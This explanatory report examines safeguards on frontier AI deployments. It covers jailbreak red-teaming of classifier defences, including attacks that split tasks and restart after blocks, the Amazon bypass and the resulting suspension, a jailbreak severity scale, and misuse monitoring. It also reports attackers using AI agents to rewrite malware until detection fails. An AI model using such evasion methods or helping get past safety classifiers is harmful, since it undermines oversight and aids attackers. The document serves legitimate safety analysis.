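Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related biology questions. It extended the block to most biology and chemistry questions because it was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough. One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

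Anthropic planned a third version for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers removed and the cybersecurity ones still on. This design is sensible because a virologist rarely needs to write exploits, and a thief who stole the virologist's login wouldn't gain the ability to write them.

The 30-day retention rule applied to both products, even when customers used them through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic said it wouldn't train models on the data, would log every time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The retained data is especially important for Mythos 5, which has fewer classifiers.

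One safeguard was invisible at first. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would, without telling the user, make Fable 5 less effective at developing competing frontier models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it. Within days, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, sending these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The hidden version would also have made assessment harder, because testers couldn't have known whether a poor answer came from a weak model or a safeguard.

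### The evidence at launch

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. This figure measures inconvenience to users, but it doesn't show how many of the switches stopped an attacker or how many attackers got through. It is also an average, and some kinds of work trigger the classifiers much more often. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Those rates imply that the classifiers diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

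Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users have little reason to complain, because the practical alternative was to use Opus 4.8 all the time. That is right for most people, but it wouldn't satisfy a biologist who paid Fable 5's higher price and got Opus 4.8's answers.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers when nobody was trying to get round them. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. These results show that the classifiers detect undisguised hacking, but a real attacker would try to disguise it.

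Most users get an answer from Opus 4.8 rather than an outright block, so Anthropic's more careful conclusion is that Fable 5 is about as useful for hacking as Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 was already on sale, Fable 5 would then add almost no risk of this kind, provided the classifiers withstand attempts to defeat them. Anthropic commissioned or ran several tests of whether they do.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
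|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a security firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
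| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each task | 5% of short tasks completed |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block to try something else, but a real attacker with an API account could do both.

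Even without those limits, 1,000 hours of testing isn't very long. If testers found a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The bounty therefore can't confidently rule out a rate at which ten equally skilled people could find one in less than a week. This calculation assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to succeed, which overstates the strength of the bounty's evidence if many participants were beginners.

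The AI Security Institute's result is more worrying, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. Within hours, the institute's testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long attacks reliably. They were still working on it when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

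Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. This is compatible with the earlier result that experts could quickly find a new jailbreak, at least for single requests.

The automated attacker provides the best comparison with older products because it used the same method on each. It could split a task into smaller pieces and start again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. But the tasks were short, and some were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

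Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, that is an evasion time of days, for attackers much more skilled than the novice they consider. Attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak, so they face that delay only once, and the plan depends on Anthropic noticing the jailbreak soon.

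All these tests were about hacking. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar, so the fraudster who writes to parents in the school's name wouldn't trigger the classifiers.

### The order of 12 June

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials on 11 June after Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Officials spoke with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It was the first time the U.S. government had used such controls to halt a commercial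 AI model already in wide public use.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, not just the people the order covered.

The order also treated the two deployments as one. Mythos 5's users already had the model without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a way past Fable 5's classifiers gave them nothing new. They still lost access, including defenders who were using the model to repair critical software. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

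### Whether the finding added risk

The two sides disagree about what happened on the calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group with links to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

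They also disagree about how much the finding mattered. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

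Anthropic also argued that Amazon's researchers had got only into what it calls the "safety margin", and hadn't reached anything it was seriously trying to protect. The margin consists of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that a jailbreak which gets slightly past them still produces nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

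An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same national security risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic had compared the answers that one bypass produced.

Anthropic's comparison is the right one for judging the answers themselves, because an attacker gains nothing by defeating Fable 5's safeguards to get code that Haiku 4.5 would write. But the official's concern is also reasonable. Only the safeguards kept the public from the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had tested, and a method that works on an easy task may be a first step towards one that works on a hard task. Testers could check this by trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back on sale, says that the technique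 exposed no such abilities and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

The administration's remedy is harder to defend than its concern. Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners, so the order's terms would have left domestic criminals with access. The order would have made more sense as a response to the suspected Chinese access, if there was good evidence of it. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A company that expects to lose its product over a minor flaw has a reason to look less hard for flaws or to keep quiet about them.

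Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. If Anthropic is right that the finding added no risk, honest programmers had more of their requests flagged in order to block something that attackers could get elsewhere.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

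The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
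| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

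Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Using a jailbreak to find the flaw today would get CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would get CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

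The scale measures against current tools, so it has the same rising-baseline problem as marginal risk. That doesn't matter much for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor guide to whether the overall danger is growing.

The scale also rates techniques that someone has already found, while the official's objection was partly about what people might find next. The company that chooses the four scores can choose low ones, which weakens the rule against lowering a level. An independent scorer would help, particularly when the company's product is at stake.

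In the same period, Anthropic also said it would start deploying preliminary defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and would staff a team around the clock to watch for reports. It promised the U.S. government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

### Later versions and the November pause

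Over the next few months Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules that define harmful biology content and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then switched to a weaker model on biology questions about 85% less often. People could now ask it about laboratory results or symptoms, though it still didn't answer professional research questions.

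According to Anthropic, the next version, Fable 5.1, allowed anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do something close to this in June. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had said that it didn't want to block all vulnerability finding, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to repair. It still aimed to block the automatic writing of exploits.

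Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations seeking access to Mythos to two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, so organisations can now formally apply for the biology tier planned in June.

Some customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. This route restricts what the model can be used for more than who can use it. An assessor would need to check whether a customer could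 scan somebody else's code, and whether the product reveals enough about a flaw to help someone exploit it.

In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That could well be true, since most blocks on a public service are probably false alarms and a better classifier would remove many of them. But the drop in blocks can't confirm it. If only 1 in 530 blocked requests were harmful, as in the earlier invented example, a classifier could let every harmful request through and total blocks would fall by just 0.2%. Only tests with harmful requests, including disguised ones, can show whether the safeguards are still as strong.

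Three weeks later, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

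This release pause is separate from the training delay that drew most of the attention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The training delay is provisionally set to end in January, while the release pause will last until the classifiers are good enough.

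The pause is consistent with the claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are adequate. If a more capable model would do more damage when misused, the same rate of successful jailbreaks adds more risk, so the classifiers have to improve just to keep the risk from rising. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic can keep offering new models to vetted customers. Anthropic gave up sales by pausing, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But Amodei's statement gives no figure for the required standard, such as a maximum jailbreak rate or a minimum evasion time. When general releases resume, outsiders will need such a figure to tell whether the classifiers improved or Anthropic lowered its standard.

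## Monitoring a deployment and measuring whether its controls work

Tests before launch measure what hired testers can do. After launch, the provider can study real users, but it has to find the few who misuse the model, and they try to look like ordinary users.

### Requests, accounts and groups of accounts

A provider can look at a single request, at the history of one account, or at patterns across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake local news sites. This misuse would have been very hard to spot in single requests, because a columnist or a student might also ask a model to rewrite a news story with a political slant. Across its requests, however, the agency had Claude rewrite the same stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, always in a fixed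 format that its software could publish automatically.

An account's history is easier to judge than one request because weak clues add up. As an invented example, suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a propaganda business. If rewriting news with a slant is 50 times as common among those accounts as among honest ones, an account that does it has about a 1 in 200 chance of belonging to such a business. If writing opposite versions of the same story is 100 times as common, an account that does both has about a 1 in 3 chance. A third clue that is 20 times as common raises the chance to about 10 in 11. None of these clues would justify a ban by itself. The calculation treats the clues as independent, which is optimistic because a teacher preparing a lesson on media bias might do the first two things for the same innocent reason.

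Some misuse becomes clear only when the provider compares accounts, as with the coordinated accounts that copied Claude's answers. In another case, several groups of data thieves had their own tools and habits, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation, which it associates with the extortion group ShinyHunters.

Account histories take time to build up, though, and an attack may be over first. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviews accounts once a day would have caught them only after the theft. To stop fast attacks, a provider still has to act on single requests and accept the false alarms that result.

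When someone steals an API key, the password that software uses to reach a model, the provider sees their requests alongside the owner's long and respectable history. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. A description of each customer's expected use can help the provider spot stolen keys. If someone suddenly used the biology tutoring firm's key to probe web servers, the provider could suspect theft without knowing who had the key, although the same requests would look normal from the invented security-testing firm.

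A provider can do much less to monitor customers whose data it doesn't retain. It can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, count the requests and record their timing. But it can't reread a conversation to see whether a flag was a false alarm, or search old traffic when it learns of a new misuse technique. Outside tips also become less useful. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Without stored conversations, it would have had little to check the tip against.

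Keeping all conversations for 30 days is only a partial solution, because an investigator who gets a tip in June still can't see what an account did in March. Keeping only flagged conversations protects customers' privacy better, but it leaves no record of misuse that the classifiers missed.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The hackers included a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Another group, which included two undergraduates in Hunan, China, had Claude search around the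 clock for unknown flaws in security products.

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know who employed them. Much of the centre's published material seemed to be those people's own research, not AI output.

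OpenAI had closed accounts behind another fake institute in August. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website. They had filled the site without OpenAI's models, and 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from work published elsewhere. Closing the accounts removed a source of promotional posts but left the website and its social media channels in place.

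Google's newest report, from November, describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers' system compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it automatically. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

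The companies find cases in different ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's own Gemini models and on the work of a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims, so Google can also find attacks that used somebody else's model. Anthropic can often see a propaganda campaign while its operators are still planning it, but loses sight of it once it is live.

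It is hard to tell from these case studies how many accounts were closed. OpenAI refers to "a cluster" of accounts in the August case, and Anthropic banned the ShinyHunters affiliates' accounts without saying how many they had. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in total in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but a ban can follow any breach of its terms, including use from a country it doesn't serve. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose accounts that had enough detail to study, so someone who asked for one piece of code and left was less likely to be included. The finding that attackers now use AI in the later, more complex stages of their work may partly reflect that choice.

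None of these figures estimates total misuse. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening new accounts. Anthropic describes its case studies as notable and novel rather than typical, so they help identify new misuse paths but can't be used to work out how common each one is.

The evidence about harm is also thin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men and was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including reports on their own takings. OpenAI couldn't verify it, and the scammers may have exaggerated to their bosses. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. It said it had stopped several operations before they could find an audience, but some of those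 would probably have failed anyway.

Anthropic also reports that only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers. The low count could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers were satisfied with older models, or that Anthropic missed misuse of the newer ones.

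### Grok's image editing as a natural experiment

Outsiders can rarely count a product's misuse because most conversations are private. Grok was an exception in December 2025 and January 2026. Users of the social network X could reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The difference is mostly unsurprising, since the Center counted images of men and children as well as women and covered two more days.

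The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted, and used AI to help sort them (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026)). It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). With a sample that large, chance would shift the result by less than one percentage point, so sorting errors matter more. If one in ten of the "sexualised" labels was wrong, the estimate of 3 million sexualised images would be about 300,000 too high, unless the AI had also missed some sexualised images.

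The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is much less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from a picture.

Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the Center didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million figure therefore isn't a count of images made without consent. It also leaves out any images made with Grok that Grok didn't post on X.

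X's first restriction came on 8 or 9 January, when it limited Grok's image tools to paying users. The increase in images then slowed but didn't stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a summary of the Times' reporting. The slowdown is weak evidence that the restriction worked, because several governments had also opened investigations, the episode was in the news around the world, and some users were probably getting bored. The Center's count can't show whether the restriction worked, because it covered only the 11 days ending on 8 January.

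Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. A national block makes the tool harder to use in that country, but people elsewhere can still make images of its residents. Neither block's effect can be isolated from the worldwide totals.

A few days later X added technical limits on editing pictures of real people, along with its own regional blocks. On 15 January the Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct web address. These findings show a serious failure to remove old images, but they don't measure whether Grok still made new ones.

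The episode is good evidence of how fast misuse can grow, but poor evidence of which restriction reduced it. Testers could have learned more by sending Grok the same requests every day, using photos of adults who had agreed to take part. They would have needed to use free and paid accounts in several countries and to test both X and Grok's separate app. If free accounts had stopped getting images on 9 January while paid accounts still got them, the effect of the payment rule would have been clear.

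Even without that test, it is clear that the payment rule changed who could make the images, while the limits on editing changed what Grok would make for anyone. A subscription is a poor check for this kind of misuse because paying for X doesn't show that someone has the subject's consent.

### Where banned users go

A provider can measure a fall in misuse of its own product, but some of that misuse may have moved to another model or tool (displacement). Suppose a provider bans 100 scammers who each do the same amount of harm. Thirty give up, and 70 move to another model that makes them 80% as effective. In the provider's records, all 100 are gone, but the scammers still do 56% as much harm as before, so displacement has cancelled more than half of the benefit.

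Nobody has good figures for either number in that example, but some individual cases are informative. In the February report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. An organisation of that size can replace one model fairly easily. The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or less effective, but there is no version planned with ChatGPT's help to compare it with.

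Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that the company exposed in October 2024 and banned again a year later. By then the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that more and more of the people it banned seemed to be using several models, so they would still have had other models after losing ChatGPT.

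Some evidence also suggests that displacement is incomplete. Google's automated attackers combined models on their own machines with frontier models, the most advanced ones available. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an underground service advertised its own AI model but relied on commercial APIs. Criminals also go to great trouble to steal access to closed models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. If a free model had been just as good for its purposes, the group would have had less reason to try. But stolen keys are also attractive because the victim pays the bill and gets the blame.

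For intimate images, the Grok episode suggests that convenience matters a lot. The Times reported that the burst of images surpassed entire collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Downloadable image models had existed for years, so many of Grok's users had presumably never bothered to set one up. When a convenient tool disappears, some of these users will probably stop. The most determined will download a model, and they may also do the most harm to a particular victim.

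### Whether delay is worth having

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". Even a closed model can leak, or competitors can copy it. As hacking ability spreads, restricting any one deployment does less to prevent misuse overall. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI systems that can attack, use them only in closely monitored test networks, and turn what they learn into defensive tools.

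The usual reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable. If the lag that the AI Security Institute measured still holds, defenders with early access to a closed model have four to seven months to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

How much the delay helps depends on the attack. Zhuo and colleagues consider criminals who try thousands of poorly protected targets and need only a few successes. An older model may be good enough for that, and if so, restricting the newest one gains no time. The delay is more useful against attacks that only the newest models can manage, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Restrictions gain almost no time against sexualised images, because models that can make them are already on people's computers.

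Defenders also have to install the repairs. The system that Google found learns about flaws from the updates that fix them, so each update gives attackers a clue to a flaw in every computer that doesn't have it yet. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits, most of which didn't work, appeared within days of an October update to PHP, a programming language used for websites. Still, if defenders get a six-month head start on finding flaws but take six weeks to install the updates, they are exposed for those six weeks, and restricting the model can't prevent that.

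Access controls can still be useful despite these limits. They work best when they gain time for a particular job, so an assessor should ask what the job is, who is doing it and when they expect to finish. If nobody is using the delay, its main effect is to keep honest users from using the model.

### Correcting a deployment

When monitoring finds a problem, the provider can restrict the product without withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises as restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and use cases, with shutdown as the last option. A provider can combine these responses. The table applies them to the school tutor after a fraudster has used a teacher's login to ask parents for money.

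| Correction | What the tutoring firm could do | Who else would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspend the teacher's account | One teacher |
| Limit frequency | Allow each teacher five messages to parents a day | Teachers sending end-of-term reports |
| Restrict a feature | Turn off the email tool | Every teacher who sends reports |
| Restrict a use | Block messages about payments | Staff collecting money for a school trip |
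| Shut down | Take the tutor offline | All 2,000 pupils |

The firm should suspend the account at once, but that won't be enough if it doesn't know how the fraudster got the password. Turning off the email tool until the firm finds out would stop the fraud on every account and let pupils keep studying. Shutting down the whole tutor would add little protection. A shutdown makes more sense when a provider can't separate the dangerous use from the rest, or can't restrict the right people, as when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

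The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Preparation is the easiest to neglect. If the firm decides in advance that two complaints from parents are enough to turn off the email tool, and authorizes someone on duty to do it, the tool can be off within minutes. Otherwise the decision may wait for a meeting, where someone may argue for keeping the tool on because many schools bought the product for its reports.

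O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to correcting a deployment. A developer that restricts its product loses customers, and some of the misuse may move to a competitor that does nothing. Sharing information about the misuse reduces the coordination problem, since the competitor can then look for the same people. Few of these corrections are possible for an open-weight model.

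### Measures worth tracking

A provider needs regular figures to tell whether its controls are working, and ban counts are inadequate for this. The following measures would be more informative, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted misuse accounts caught, and how quickly | How well monitoring detects known kinds of misuse | Testers may behave differently from criminals |
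| Time that paid testers need to get round the safeguards | Whether the safeguards are getting weaker | A skilled outsider may know a faster way |
| Share of outside tips about operations the provider already knew of | How much the provider misses | Tips mostly concern operations that someone can see |
| Time from an account's first harmful request to its ban | How much an offender can do before losing access | It covers only the offenders who get caught |
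| Share of banned users who return | Whether bans last | The most skilful returners go unnoticed |
| Share of bans reversed on appeal | How often the provider punishes honest users | Many people never appeal |

Planted accounts are probably the best place to start, because the provider knows which accounts the monitoring team should find. It could have staff run 50 accounts that imitate fraudsters, without telling the team which ones they are. If the team finds 30 of them after a median of four days, the provider has a detection rate and a delay that it can compare with next quarter's. Customers whose data the provider doesn't retain need a separate test, since a detection rate from ordinary accounts won't apply to them.

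Outside tips can give a rough estimate of the misuse that a provider misses. Suppose the provider's own monitoring finds 80 operations in a year, and outside researchers find 20, including 12 that the provider also found. The provider caught 60% of the operations that the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 133 in total, and neither group found about 45 of them.

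Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, but people misusing a model, unlike fish, may try to avoid detection by both sides. Researchers have a chance of finding a propaganda campaign because it has to publish something, but a careful thief may leave no trace that either side would recognise, so the true total is probably higher than 133. The estimate is also useless if most of the tips come from people who learned about the operations from the provider's own reports.

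## Attributing harm to a deployment or to a model

After someone has misused an AI system, an investigator may need to work out how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the way a company deployed it. This means asking whether the harm would have happened with the same model deployed differently, and whether it would have happened with another model deployed in the same way. The answers matter partly because a developer can retrain its model, while a firm like the one behind the biology tutor can usually change only its own product.

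### Two models, each deployed in two ways

Suppose two models, A and B, are each available through an open service that anyone can join and a gated service for verified users. The table gives invented figures for misuse incidents per 100,000 sessions.

| | Open | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 4 |
| Model B | 12 | 3 |

Switching from model B on a gated service to model A on an open one adds 17 incidents. If the model changes first, that adds 1 incident, and opening the service adds 16. If the service opens first, that adds 9, and changing the model adds 8. The model therefore accounts for either 1 or 8 of the 17 incidents, and the deployment for the rest, depending only on the order of the changes. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.5 incidents to the model and 12.5 to the deployment.

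Averaging the two orders is no more correct than using either one. Changing only the model adds 1 incident and changing only the deployment adds 9, which leaves 7 that occur only when both change. Averaging assigns half of those 7 to each cause, but the figures give no reason to prefer an equal split. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly attributes the deaths after Hurricane Katrina to several causes acting together.

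For most decisions, it is more useful to ask what each change to the current service would prevent. If the current service is A open, gating it would prevent 16 incidents and replacing the model would prevent 8. Doing both would prevent 17, not 24, because 7 of the incidents could be prevented either way. A regulator who added the two companies' estimates of what they could prevent would count those 7 twice.

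The same figures give a rough estimate of the chance that a change would have prevented a single incident. If gating would prevent 16 of the 20 incidents on A open and cause no new ones, there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented any particular one. For replacing the model, the chance is 40%. Civil courts often ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, and by that test the deployment would count as a cause but the choice of model wouldn't. The details of a case can change this conclusion. For example, gating might have made no difference if the offender had a stolen login for a verified account.

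### Why real comparisons mislead

Real services have different users. Suppose people with bad intentions account for 100 of every 100,000 sessions on A open and succeed in 20% of them, which gives the 20 incidents. On A gated, they account for 25 of every 100,000 sessions and succeed in 16% of them, which gives the 4. The gated service's filters are only slightly better, and most of the difference comes from who uses each service.

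Some of those people stay away from the gated service only because the open one is easier. If the provider gated both, these people might borrow or buy a verified account. If 50 of the original 100 sessions continued and 16% succeeded, there would be 8 incidents instead of 4, so the gate would prevent 12 incidents rather than the 16 implied by the table. Attackers may also prefer model A because it is more capable, which would exaggerate the difference between the models.

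Differences in detection can also distort the comparison. If the open service detected only half of its incidents and the gated one detected all of them, the true rates would be 40 and 4.

A provider could get better evidence by gating a randomly chosen half of its existing accounts for a month. It would have to link accounts that belong to the same person, because someone who failed the check could open another account in the other half.

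### Reconstructing an incident

An investigator with a full log can partly answer both questions by replaying the requests. They can test the deployment by sending the requests to the same model behind stricter filters, and test the model by sending them to another model behind the original filters. Anthropic did something like the second test when it gave other models the problems that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5. An investigator should repeat each request many times because a model's answers vary. A replay can't reproduce what the offender would have done after a refusal, such as rewording the request, so it tends to overstate how well the stricter filters work.

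The provider often has no full log, because it deleted the log or never kept one. Even a complete log of the conversation may not include which version of the classifier was running that day, and a provider that frequently retrains its classifiers may be unable to recreate the old one.

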